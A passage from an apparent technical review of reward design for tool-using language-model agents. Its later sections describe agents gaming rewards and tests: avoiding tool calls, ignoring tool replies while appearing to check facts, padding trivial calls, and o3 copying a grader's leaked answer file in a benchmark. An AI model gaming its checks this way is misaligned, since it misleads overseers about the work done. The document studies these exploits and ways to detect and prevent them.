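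Another argument for discarding failed attempts comes from agents that run out of turns or tokens. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching the web and reading pages, with a limit of eight tool-calling turns. About 10% to 15% of rollouts hit the turn or token limit before giving an answer. These rollouts received a reward of −0.2, which counted towards the group's mean, but the update excluded all their tokens.

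Suppose 14 of 16 rollouts finish with an average reward of 0.6, and the other two don't finish. If the unfinished rollouts count as zero in the group's mean but are left out of the loss, the mean is 0.525 and the finished rollouts have an average advantage of +0.075 before normalisation. Training then encourages finishing without discouraging the searches in the unfinished rollouts, which may have been sensible.

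Zeng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the unfinished rollouts counted as failures in the update.

| Test | Unfinished rollouts left out of the update | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts | 0.650 | 0.631 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 0.475 | 0.457 |
| WebWalkerQA, questions about the contents of websites | 0.474 | 0.432 |
| GAIA, with four attempts per question | 0.510 | 0.497 |

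Leaving out unfinished rollouts worked better than punishing them on every test, though the gain on GAIA was only 1.3 percentage points. The table gives one score per version, so chance could explain the smaller differences. Leaving them out may help because punishing them teaches the agent to search less. Reducing the limit from eight turns to six also lowered all four scores, and models that made more calls in these experiments tended to be more accurate.

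### Attempts that run too long

Shang and colleagues tried overlong filtering on their mathematics agent. This method discards any rollout that exceeds the length limit, so that training doesn't punish good reasoning merely for being long. It brought no benefit and increased the share of overlong rollouts. They suspect that many of these rollouts contained repeated text, and that the model had no reason to stop repeating itself without a negative signal.

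They went back to treating overlong rollouts as failures. During the first training stage, which had an 8,000-token limit, the share of overlong rollouts rose above 10% several times, but each time the model soon adjusted and the share fell again.

Other experiments suggest that the right treatment depends on why rollouts hit the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested overlong filtering at several stages of training a model for mathematics. Filtering made training more stable and improved the results with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but training did better without it at 32,000. A tight limit cuts off many sound attempts, so punishing them adds noise, whereas an attempt still unfinished after 32,000 tokens has more likely gone wrong. This can't explain everything, because the *Skywork* experiment found no lasting gain from discarding at the tighter limit.

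*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a compromise for coding models, which is to discard only a fraction of the overlong responses that pass two checks. The response must not be incorrect, and its last 128 tokens must differ from the 128 before them, which is a simple test for repetition. This made training more stable than discarding all overlong responses or none, and it led to better final performance. When all overlong responses were discarded, results improved quickly at first but soon declined. Higher discard rates also made responses grow faster and settle closer to the length limit. Even at a rate of 30%, responses grew about as fast as when all overlong ones were discarded, so partial discarding doesn't fully remove the incentive to write too much.

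Discarding can also remove too much data. In one run in *What Broke & Why*, a large share of the attempts were legitimately long, and discarding all those that hit the length limit removed most of the batch. Few groups still had enough attempts with different rewards to learn from. The reward stopped rising, and the training loss did not show why. The remedy was to raise the length limit so that the good attempts could finish.

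### When a small model stopped writing valid JSON

Letting a model continue after an invalid call can destabilize training. In an early version of their system, Zeng and colleagues returned the parser's error message to the model and let the rollout continue. This worked reasonably well for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the 4-billion-parameter model began to produce many malformed calls after about 40 training steps, which crashed the training.

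They then made the software end a rollout at the first malformed call and score it as a format violation, with a reward of −0.2. Unlike unfinished rollouts, these rollouts stay in the update, so training makes the malformed call less likely.

Zeng and colleagues don't explain why the small model collapsed. One possibility is a loophole like Cursor's. A model that keeps making malformed calls eventually runs out of turns, and if training already excluded unfinished rollouts from the update, it would never have discouraged those calls. Or the smaller model may simply have been worse at recovering from errors, so that one malformed call led to more.

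Ending the rollout and punishing it seems to have worked for malformed JSON, but similar treatment of void turns did badly in *SimpleTIR*. Zeng and colleagues first trained their model on well-formed examples, which probably made malformed calls less common at the start of reinforcement learning. The *SimpleTIR* model had no such training, and its void turns tended to follow strings of improbable tokens, which can produce very large updates when the advantage is negative. A malformed call to which the model assigns high probability is less likely to cause such updates, and it can become more common if it goes unpunished.

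### Choosing among the successes

Shang and colleagues' method, Resample on Correct, discourages failed tool calls without penalising them or discarding the attempts that fail. It keeps the outcome reward and changes only which rollouts enter the update. They reject penalties because these need careful tuning, are open to reward hacking, and can stop a model from exploring early in training, when its reasoning is still weak.

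For each problem, the model makes 32 attempts, twice as many as the update needs. The software keeps about half of the wrong attempts, chosen at random, so that training still covers many kinds of failure. It also keeps about half of the correct ones, but here it favours clean attempts. Each correct attempt has an error ratio:

$$p_{\text{err}} = \frac{\text{failed calls}}{\text{all calls}}.$$

An attempt without any tool calls gets a ratio of 0.5, to encourage tool use. The software then adds a format penalty, which is 1 if the attempt doesn't mark its final answer properly. If it marks more than one final answer, the penalty is the number of extra answers divided by the number of turns, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of keeping an attempt is inversely proportional to the total.

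Four correct attempts at the tower question, all with proper formatting, would have these ratios:

| Correct attempt | Error ratio |
|---|---|
| Three calls, none fails | 0 |
| Three calls, one fails | 0.33 |
| No calls | 0.5 |
| Four calls, three fail | 0.75 |

The attempt with one failure is 2.25 times as likely to be chosen as the attempt with three. The inverse of zero is undefined, so the software presumably adds a small constant, which would make it choose the attempt with no failures almost every time.

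Messy attempts still receive full credit when they enter the update, but fewer of them enter, and clean attempts gradually replace them. As a result, the share of failing calls in correct rollouts didn't level off the way it had under plain GRPO.

In a 300-step comparison, the model trained with Resample on Correct was more accurate throughout training than the one trained with plain GRPO and the same tool, on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Its responses were also much shorter. After 510 steps of the full training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.6% on the 2024 problems and 69.8% on the 2025 problems, up from 3.3% and 0% before reinforcement learning. Its general tool calling did not improve, and its score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard fell slightly, from 63.1% to 60.8%.

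Cleaner examples may not explain the whole gain over plain GRPO, which made only 16 attempts per problem instead of 32. On a problem with a 5% chance of success per attempt, going from 16 attempts to 32 raises the chance of at least one success from 56% to 81%. The selection rule rounds the number of wrong attempts down, so a single success among 32 would always enter the update, however messy it was. A fairer comparison would give plain GRPO 16 attempts chosen at random from 32. Shang and colleagues also don't compare their method with a penalty for failed calls, so they support their preference for resampling over penalties more by argument than by a direct test.

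A model could game this method too, by adding trivial calls that run without error. Four such calls would cut the error ratio of the attempt with three failures from 0.75 to 0.375 and roughly double its chance of selection. The shorter responses suggest that the models didn't do this.

### Can the model influence what training discards?

Discarding failed attempts may be safe only when the model can't control whether they are discarded. Cursor's experience is consistent with this, since a model can produce a broken call at any time. So is the evidence on overlong rollouts, at least in the experiments where discarding them made them more common.

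*SimpleTIR* and *SynPlanResearch-R1* fit this pattern less well. A model can easily write a turn with neither code nor an answer, or use up eight turns by repeating a search. Training left these attempts out of the update, yet both models scored better as a result. If either model had learned to escape difficult questions this way, its test scores should have fallen, because an attempt without an answer earns nothing.

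A model's ability to trigger the discard causes trouble only if training also reinforces the escape, which happens faster when the model already tries it often. In the equation for broken calls, the logarithm of the odds *q*/(1 − *q*) grows at the constant rate *b* − *p*. Raising the chance of escaping from 10% to 50% adds 2.2 to that logarithm, while raising it from 0.1% to 50% adds 6.9 and so takes about three times as long. Zeng and colleagues trained for only 80 steps and kept unfinished rollouts in the mean, which weakens the incentive to escape. Void turns in *SimpleTIR* also seem to have come from unstable generation, which is hard to reproduce on demand. Cursor's loop keeps running on live requests, so even a rare escape has more time to become common.

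The hypothesis is also too lenient, because a model may influence how often a failure happens without being able to cause it. Suppose an agent can choose between two search services. One is down half the time but leads to a correct answer in 80% of attempts when it works. The other always works and leads to a correct answer in 60% of attempts. If training discards every attempt that hits an outage, the first service looks better, even though users would get a correct answer from it only 40% of the time.

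Discarding an attempt leaves the agent's incentives unchanged only if the probability of a discard doesn't depend on anything the agent does. A random crash of the training computer meets this condition. Server errors often don't, and Agent World Model traced most of its server errors to particular behaviours of the agent. Resample on Correct meets the condition for wrong attempts because its software drops about half of them at random, so breaking a call on a hard problem doesn't make an attempt more likely to be dropped. For correct attempts, the probability does depend on the agent's behaviour, but the agent gains nothing from a discard because it loses a positive signal.

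Developers who discard rollouts for stability can still check whether this lets the model escape penalties for failure. They can record how often each task's attempts are discarded and compare that with the task's success rate before training. If the discard rate rises mainly on tasks the model used to fail, as in Cursor's case, those attempts should count as failures.

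## How can an agent obey every rule and still fail the task?

Once Cursor counted Composer's broken calls as failures, a parser was enough to catch them, but an agent can also fail in ways that no parser detects. It can stop using its tools, so it makes no invalid calls (avoidance). It can call a tool correctly and ignore the result (empty compliance). It can also use valid calls to reach a high score without doing the intended work.

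### Avoidance: no calls, no mistakes

ScienceOne AI (2026), in *S1-VL*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to answer questions about scientific images. The model can write Python code to crop, enlarge or mark the image before it answers, up to eight times per question. The original reward for the last stage of training was

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{tool}}.$$

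The first term, *r*<sub>acc</sub>, is 1 for a correct answer. The second, *r*<sub>con</sub>, is the average of two scores from a judge model, one for whether the reasoning leads to the answer and one for whether the last crop shows what the question requires. The last term, meant to discourage excess calls, was highest for zero calls or one and lower for two or more.

The model learned to make no tool calls. A rollout without calls got a perfect tool score and skipped the check on the crop, which made a high consistency score easier to earn. A call therefore increased the reward only if it made a correct answer more likely, and a bad crop lowered the reward.

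In the revised reward, the tool score for *n* calls is 0 if *n* = 0, and otherwise

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{(n-1)\pi}{7}\right).$$

This gives 1 for a single call and falls to 0 at eight. ScienceOne AI halved the tool score's weight to 0.1 and used the other 0.1 for a bonus for any rollout with at least one call. The table compares the two rewards for correct answers with sound reasoning, assuming the original tool score fell along the same curve after the first call.

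| Rollout | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call, useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Eight calls, useful last crop | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The revision removes the advantage of making no calls, but a useless crop now earns more than no crop. The reward can also be higher with the tool even when the tool makes the model less accurate. According to the paper's text, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to zero, although the printed formula omits this. If the text is correct, a model that answers correctly 90% of the time without the tool averages a reward of 0.72, and it could earn the same with useful crops and only 72% accuracy.

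ScienceOne AI reports that the change eliminated the problem, citing plots that show a steadier reward during training after the revision. But the plots don't show how many tool calls the model made. The reward levels before and after the revision aren't comparable either, because the two runs used different reward formulas, and a model that had stopped using its tool could still have scored well under the original formula.

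The last training stage, which used the revised reward, raised the score on a test of fine detail in 4K images from 86.40 to 91.38. This suggests, indirectly, that the model was using its tool productively, but there is no comparable score for a model trained with the original reward.

A bonus like this may also increase calls without improving the model's judgement about when to make them. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested an extra reward of 0.1 for correct answers that used a crop-and-zoom tool. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool much more often, both on questions it got wrong without the tool and on those it already got right.

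A fall in tool use is not always a failure. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a model that had already learned to locate objects in images with a tool was then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of attempts that used the tool fell from about 20% to about 2% within 80 steps, while accuracy on questions about three-dimensional scenes rose to 59.2%. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduced calls by penalising them mainly on easy questions. Their agents made 18% to 25% fewer calls than agents trained with GRPO and performed 7% to 10% better on average. Avoiding tools is a fault when the agent skips calls that would have helped, and we can't tell whether it did so from the number of calls.

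### When later calls lower the score

An agent can also learn to avoid calls when the reward assesses each one separately. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a small model to score individual calls, using labels from DeepSeek-R1. The labels covered the calls in 10,000 search rollouts and rated each call on necessity (whether it helped the task progress) and quality (whether the query was a good one). A call counted as good only if it passed both tests. The trained scorer then supplied an auxiliary reward for each call.

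In a simple version of this design, GRPO normalises the scores of all the calls in a group together. Errors accumulate over a rollout, so later calls tend to score lower. The agent can avoid these low scores by stopping early. In the following hypothetical group, two attempts make one call and two make three calls.

| Attempt | Scores of its calls | Normalised together | Normalised turn by turn |
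|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | +0.87, −0.29, −0.87 | 0, 0, +1 |
| 4 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | +0.87, −0.29, −2.02 | 0, 0, −1 |

Attempt 3 makes the better of the two third calls, but the simple version discourages that call. Ma, Yang and colleagues instead compare first calls only with first calls, second with second, and so on. The scores for each turn then average zero, so training neither rewards nor penalises an extra call on average, and it favours the better third call over the worse one.

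On seven sets of factual questions, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 2.36 tool calls with the simple version and 2.72 with the turn-by-turn version. Accuracy was 41.18% with the simple version and 42.47% with the turn-by-turn version, a gap small enough that differences between training runs could explain it. The call counts still support the proposed mechanism, since the simple version led to fewer calls on every set.

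Rewarding good calls whether or not they were needed caused the opposite problem. The table shows results for the same 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, with a limit of five searches.

| What the reward for each call measures | Searches per question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for calls | Not reported | 32.75 |
| Quality only | 3.96 | 31.07 |
| Necessity only | 2.82 | 32.29 |
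| Quality and necessity | 2.75 | 34.93 |

When rewarded only for quality, the model searched more than with either of the other two rewards, and scored lower than with no reward for calls. Quality is a stricter standard than validity, because a valid query can be vague or irrelevant. Rewarding only validity would therefore leave at least as much room for pointless calls.

### Empty compliance: calls that change nothing

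An agent answering the tower question could search for both heights, receive 828 and 330, and then calculate the answer from heights it remembered from its original training. The calls are valid and the answer is correct, but the agent didn't use the search results. This becomes a problem when the agent's memory is wrong or out of date, because the agent will appear to have checked its facts.

An agent can earn a high reward by making properly formatted calls and giving correct answers, while its reasoning doesn't causally depend on what the tools return. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. They restrict the term to tools that retrieve information, such as search engines and knowledge databases, because the effect of a calculator or code interpreter is easier to observe.

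They look for two signs. The first is that the agent settles on a narrow pattern of calls regardless of the question. They retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with a wider choice of information sources and rewards only for format and correct answers. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that reads the pages that search finds. This is weak evidence by itself, since an agent might prefer web search because it works well.

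The other, more direct sign is that the agent doesn't act differently when a tool's reply changes meaningfully, as it should if it uses the reply. Ma, Huang and colleagues replaced the text of some replies with the word "content" but kept the structure. In their published example, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. They describe this as a consistent pattern but don't report how often it happened.

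### Rewards for using the evidence

To discourage such behaviour, Ma, Huang and colleagues give every retrieved passage an identifier. After each reply, the agent must say whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the passages it relied on. The reward has three parts.

Each step scores +1 if the tags parse, the cited passages exist, and the agent cites something if and only if it has said "yes" to helpfulness. Otherwise the step scores −1. The citation reward is the average of these scores, so adding correctly cited steps to a rollout that already has a perfect score doesn't increase the reward.

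The sensitivity reward tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. Suppose the agent says "yes" with probability *q*. The software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures the new probability of "yes", *q*′. The reward is *q* − *q*′, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent originally said "no", the software inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the reward is *q*′ − *q*. To limit computation, the main experiments test only one step per rollout.

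For the answer reward, one model scores how well the cited evidence supports the answer and another score measures whether the answer is correct:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \alpha\,R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{correct}}.$$

The weight α falls as the agent's average accuracy rises, so correctness matters more later in training. The total reward is the average of the citation, sensitivity and answer rewards, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

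With these rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model beat the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven question sets, by 4.2 to 10.6 points as scored by a judge model and by 0.6 to 7.6 points in word overlap with the reference answers. When Ma, Huang and colleagues added an irrelevant tool on a set of biomedical questions, their model's score also fell less, from 45.6 to 43.9, than the original DeepResearcher's, which fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

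Part of the lead may come from the worked examples by GPT-5 that their model was trained on before reinforcement learning. A model trained only on those examples did much worse, but they may have made the reinforcement learning more effective.

### Can an agent fake the evidence too?

An agent could still earn all three rewards without using the evidence in its answer. The sensitivity test changes the evidence and measures only the agent's verdict on whether it is helpful. The test doesn't let the agent continue, so it can't show whether the later reasoning or the answer would also change. An agent can therefore pass by recognising whether a passage is on the right topic.

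The next table shows the formula's results late in training, when α is close to zero, assuming a sensitivity reward of 0.7 wherever the agent cites evidence.

| Rollout | Citation | Sensitivity | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the correct answer from a cited passage | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Recalls the correct answer, cites a relevant passage | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Cites relevant passages, answers wrongly | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.57 |
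| Recalls the correct answer, makes no calls | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The first two rollouts receive the same reward. The score for supporting evidence wouldn't distinguish them earlier in training either, because a passage that states the answer supports it whether or not the agent read it. A reader can still use the citation to check the answer. The wrong answer in the third row is a clearer failure, yet it receives a higher reward than a correct answer without tool calls.

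Another weakness of the test for agents that say "no" is that it rewards sensitivity to relevance rather than accuracy. A language model writes the inserted passage, which may be false, but the agent still earns more if it becomes more confident that the passage is helpful.

A better test would change a fact the answer depends on. If the search reply gave the Burj Khalifa's height as 838 metres instead of 828, an agent that relied on the reply would answer 508 instead of 498. An agent that noticed the error and searched again would also show that it had read the reply. Ma, Huang and colleagues don't report this measurement for final answers, so their results show that the agent is more accurate, but not how often its answers depend on the evidence.

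### Cheating with valid calls

An agent can also make full use of what its tools return and still cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. Each agent gets a shell, a Python interpreter and file access in an isolated environment. The tasks fall into four families: processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs, and reconstructing a dataset from several files. Each family has six steps, which the agent attempts separately or in chains.

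A program outside the environment recomputes the correct result. Separate software searches the record of commands and file access for six kinds of exploit, such as reading leaked answers, tampering with the evaluation, or inventing the output of a skipped step. A run can therefore produce the correct result and still contain an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found real exploits in 47, while none of 50 unflagged runs contained one.

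In one task, the agent has to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. Both calls were valid and the answer was correct. A penalty for excess calls would make this worse, because at 0.01 per call, the shortcut would earn 0.98 and the honest solution 0.92.

Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, mostly released in 2024 and 2025. The table shows six of them. The hard versions offer the same shortcuts, but an honest solution takes a median of 23 calls instead of 12.

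| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with an exploit | Runs with an exploit, hard versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The success rate is a poor measure of honesty here, since o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly the same share of tasks. All 13 models exploited more on the hard versions, which supports Thaman's view that shortcuts become attractive when honest work gets longer. In chains, exploits rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see.

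### What the two DeepSeek models can show

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap appeared in all four families of tasks.

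V3's exploit rates in individual families range from 0.4% to 0.8%, and the paper doesn't explain how such small figures arise. Thaman reports ten instances of each family per model, with six steps per instance, so even with the chains added, one exploit should amount to more than 1% of a family's runs. The rates are best read as "close to zero". This doesn't threaten the main result, because the models differ by more than 13 percentage points.

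The comparison is good evidence that something in the later training made R1-Zero more likely to cheat, because both models started from the same base model. It can't show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible because, as Thaman acknowledges, the models differ in their whole later training, not in a single component. For example, V3 may have learned to follow the intended procedure from worked examples, which R1-Zero was never trained on.

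It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning must produce cheating. Thaman says the Claude 4.5 models were trained through a broader process that includes reinforcement learning, and they had no exploits on the standard tasks. To separate the causes, a developer could start with two copies of a model already trained on worked examples, then train each with reinforcement learning in the same environment, with exploitable shortcuts for one copy and without them for the other. If exploits increased only in the copy trained with shortcuts, the chance to earn reward by cheating probably caused the increase.

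Newer agents still take shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (August 2026) planted optional shortcuts in synthetic machine-learning tasks and tested seven frontier agents. Its judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. That rate is several times higher than in Thaman's tests, but the tasks and shortcuts differ, so it doesn't show that cheating has become more common. Prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid, which suggests that many of them weren't simply confused about what counted as valid.

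### What a check on form can remove

A validity rule tests whether an action has a permitted form. It doesn't test whether the action serves the task. Write φ(τ) for everything the rule checks about a rollout τ, such as whether its calls parse, fit the schema, run and avoid exact repeats. The rule's verdict *v* depends only on those features, so for an honest rollout τ and a dishonest one τ′,

$$\phi(\tau) = \phi(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; v(\phi(\tau)) = v(\phi(\tau')).$$

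If the two rollouts are identical in everything the checker measures, both pass or both fail, so the designer has to check something that differs between them.

| Behaviour | What could give it away | Can a validity rule remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a call to escape a hard task | The call doesn't parse | Yes, if it counts as a failure |
| Repeating a test after changing nothing | The command and the environment are the same | Yes, for exact repeats |
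| Making no calls | The number of calls is zero | Yes, but one pointless call also satisfies the rule |
| Reading or changing a forbidden file | The file's location | Yes, if the designer has listed it |
| Inventing the result of a skipped step | The result differs when a program recomputes it | Not by checking the call's form |
| Ignoring a tool's reply | The answer stays the same when the reply changes | No, this needs a second run |
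| Making a call for a bad reason | The purpose of the call | No |

The flags for repeated test commands in *Lean4AgenticRL* belong in the second row. The last row includes the web searches that Yang and colleagues induced with a fake source tag, and perhaps the overly simple code that Li, Zou and Liu suspected in *ToRL*. In both cases the calls can run without errors.

Even when a rule works, the agent may switch to another behaviour further down the table. The revised reward in *S1-VL* could cause this, because it makes avoidance less attractive but rewards a useless crop more than no crop. If a designer then required a citation for every crop, the agent could add citations that had no influence on its answer.

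Restricting access is more reliable when the designer knows which shortcut to prevent. Thaman moved the graders out of the agents' reach, removed files that could leak answers, verified intermediate steps and randomised some outputs. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the share of solved tasks barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. With the leaked answers gone, o3 solved the log task as intended. Thaman still expects such measures to become less effective as models improve, unless evaluators keep adding protections against new exploits.

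## When do fixed rules punish good behaviour, and what can replace them?

A validity rule can also punish an agent for doing something sensible. A programmed rule takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and is exact about what it checks, but it relies on its author's guess about what good behaviour looks like. The more exactly a rule fixes what earns reward (its precision), the less room it leaves for good behaviour that its author didn't foresee (its flexibility). This loss of flexibility is harmless when the rule forbids a missing brace, because no useful call lacks one, but it can do a lot of harm when the rule forbids repetition.

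### A repetition detector that flagged checking

Shang and colleagues ran into this problem while developing Resample on Correct, which favours correct attempts with few failed calls. They tried adding a second criterion that made a correct attempt less likely to enter the update if it contained repetition. They took their detector from an earlier model, Phi-4-Reasoning, and used it to look for recurring n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens).

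The change hurt both the model's reasoning scores and its average response length. Shang and colleagues read the attempts that the detector had filtered out and found that it often flagged legitimate reasoning, such as two similar calls with different inputs made to verify a result. They give no figures for the loss and caution that their failed experiments don't prove such methods can't work.

In the tower task, an agent that has calculated `828 - 330` might check the result by calculating `498 + 330`. Each call, written in JSON and split at the spaces, has seven pieces. Five of them match, including the first four. Most of the repetition comes from the format that every call has to follow.

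A rule that compares only the arguments would let this check through, but it could still flag others. Suppose a long program tries every number up to 1,000 and finds a solution, and the model reruns it with a limit of 10,000 to make sure there is no other. The two programs differ in one number. If the second run finds no other solution, the replies are identical too, so the near-duplicate test of Ye and colleagues would flag the second call. If it finds another, the replies differ and the test may not flag the call.

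Some repeats are pointless. In one attempt that Shang and colleagues published, the model used a program to count the colourings of a 3×3 grid, got 24, and wrote that it would run the same program again to confirm the result. The program uses no random numbers, so a second run could only return 24. An exact-match rule would catch such a rerun without flagging either of the checks above.

The n-gram detector only affected which correct attempts were used for training and never changed the reward. A rule that confuses good behaviour with bad is therefore unsafe even outside the reward.

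### More than one right path

A rule that compares an agent's calls with a reference solution can make a similar mistake. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, point out that independent lookups can run in any order, and that an argument such as `limit`, the maximum number of results, can take many values without affecting the outcome. They built 85 simulated environments with 842 tools. Each environment has its own database, so a program can compare the database's final state with the state it should be in. Their reward is

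$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}},$$

where *R*<sub>traj</sub> measures how well the calls match the reference, *R*<sub>state</sub> measures whether the final state is right, and the last term penalises long sequences of calls.

The following hypothetical attempts show why neither score is enough. The table leaves out the length penalty.

| Attempt | Match with reference | Final state | Reward, calls only | Reward, state only | Reward, equal weights |
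|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books the right flight by another valid route | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Follows the reference but books the wrong flight | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Makes no calls when asked to look up a fare | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the reward scores only the tool calls, the agent that books the wrong flight scores higher than the one that books the right flight. On tasks that shouldn't change the database, scoring only the database state gives full marks to an agent that does nothing. Weighting calls and state equally gives the correct booking the higher score. The idle agent still earns 0.5, but this does little harm under GRPO, because every attempt that leaves the database unchanged gets the same credit for state, and subtracting the group's mean cancels it.

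Xu and colleagues tried five values of α on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Training on both scores worked better than training on either alone, and weighting them equally gave the highest peak, 41.38%. A single peak can be partly due to luck, and they report the other results only in a plot.

The combined reward didn't improve every result. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it, without first training on worked examples, scored 3.1 points higher on multi-turn tool calling but about 3.3 points lower on τ²-Bench, which tests conversations with simulated customers. The difference may be because the reinforcement-learning stage used only tool calls, without exchanges with users.

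Checking the final state also requires a database that a program can reset and read in full. The check can't show whether an agent read a private record it didn't need, because reading a record doesn't change the database.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A rule that makes few mistakes at the start of training can be wrong most of the time by the end. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad repeats and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If *b* is the share of repeats that are bad, then the share of flags that are right is

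$$\frac{0.9\,b}{0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b)}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 repeated calls.

| Share of repeats that are bad | Bad repeats flagged | Good repeats flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

As training removes bad repeats, good ones make up more of those that remain, so a larger share of the flags falls on them, even though the detector is no less accurate. At 5%, about two thirds of the penalties discourage useful behaviour.

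Whether the rule then does more harm than good depends on what each kind of flag is worth. If discouraging a bad repeat gains *g* and discouraging a good one costs *h*, the rule helps on balance as long as

$$0.9\,b\,g > 0.1\,(1-b)\,h.$$

The rule stops helping when *b* falls below 10% if losing a useful check does as much harm as a pointless repeat, and below 25% if losing the check does three times as much harm.

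A penalty can stay in place throughout training if its rule never flags a good call. For example, a parser that checks for broken JSON rejects only broken calls, however rare they become.

The effect of false alarms also depends on which behaviour they penalise. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a score too high by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly. Errors do harm when they favour or penalise particular behaviour. False alarms scattered at random over all good repeats would penalise each kind slightly, but if a detector mostly flags verification, the agent learns to stop verifying.

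Real detectors can do worse than this hypothetical one. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) built software that watches a coding agent and warns it when the agent seems stuck. A judge model then assessed whether the warnings from three of the software's detectors were justified.

| What the detector looks for | Flags | Flags judged right |
|---|---|---|
| The same sequence of action types three times in a row | 48 | 60% |
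| Three similar stretches of recent work | 1,841 | 62% |
| A repeated failure with no change in between | 154 | 71% |

If a training reward had deducted points for each flag, more than a third of the deductions would have penalised behaviour that the judge considered reasonable. A cruder screen for excessive exploration flagged 3,191 searches with unusually long outputs or running times, and the judge confirmed only 799 of them. Yang and colleagues kept that screen out of the live warnings because a task may require a broad search.

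### Should a rule fade out during training?

The false-alarm calculation is a reason to lower a rule's weight as the fault becomes rare, but the fault could return if only the penalty was suppressing it.

Some evidence suggests that habits can outlast the rewards that produced them. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained first with rewards for tool use and then with a reward for the answer alone. During the second stage, the model still made about three to five calls per sample, whereas a model trained only for accuracy made about one. Bad habits could presumably persist in the same way. If an early rule has trained an agent not to check its results, the agent may rarely try checking again, and the outcome reward can't reinforce checking when none of the agent's attempts include it.

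The decaying bonus in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* follows a similar logic, but it encourages calls instead of penalising bad ones. Neither experiment compares a permanent repetition rule with one that fades out. A training team could use its own data to decide when to relax the rule, by reviewing a sample of flagged calls every few hundred steps and reducing the penalty once too few of them are bad repeats. It would have to keep counting bad repeats afterwards, in case they came back.

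### A penalty that depends on difficulty

In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues use a penalty that grows during training. They argue that penalising every call equally discourages exploration on hard questions, where tools are most useful. Abdelaziz and colleagues allow slack in their call budgets for a similar reason.

For each question, the model makes 16 attempts, and the software disables tools in at least two of them to show whether the model can manage without. The reward for each attempt is then multiplied by

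$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c-c_{\min})}.$$

Here *d* is the share of the 16 attempts that failed, *c* is the number of calls in the attempt, and *c*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt. β is 1 in the main experiments. An attempt without calls keeps its full reward.

| Correct attempts | Reward kept with one extra call | Reward kept with two extra calls |
|---|---|---|
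| 14 of 16 | 45% | 24% |
| 8 of 16 | 68% | 57% |
| 2 of 16 | 92% | 89% |

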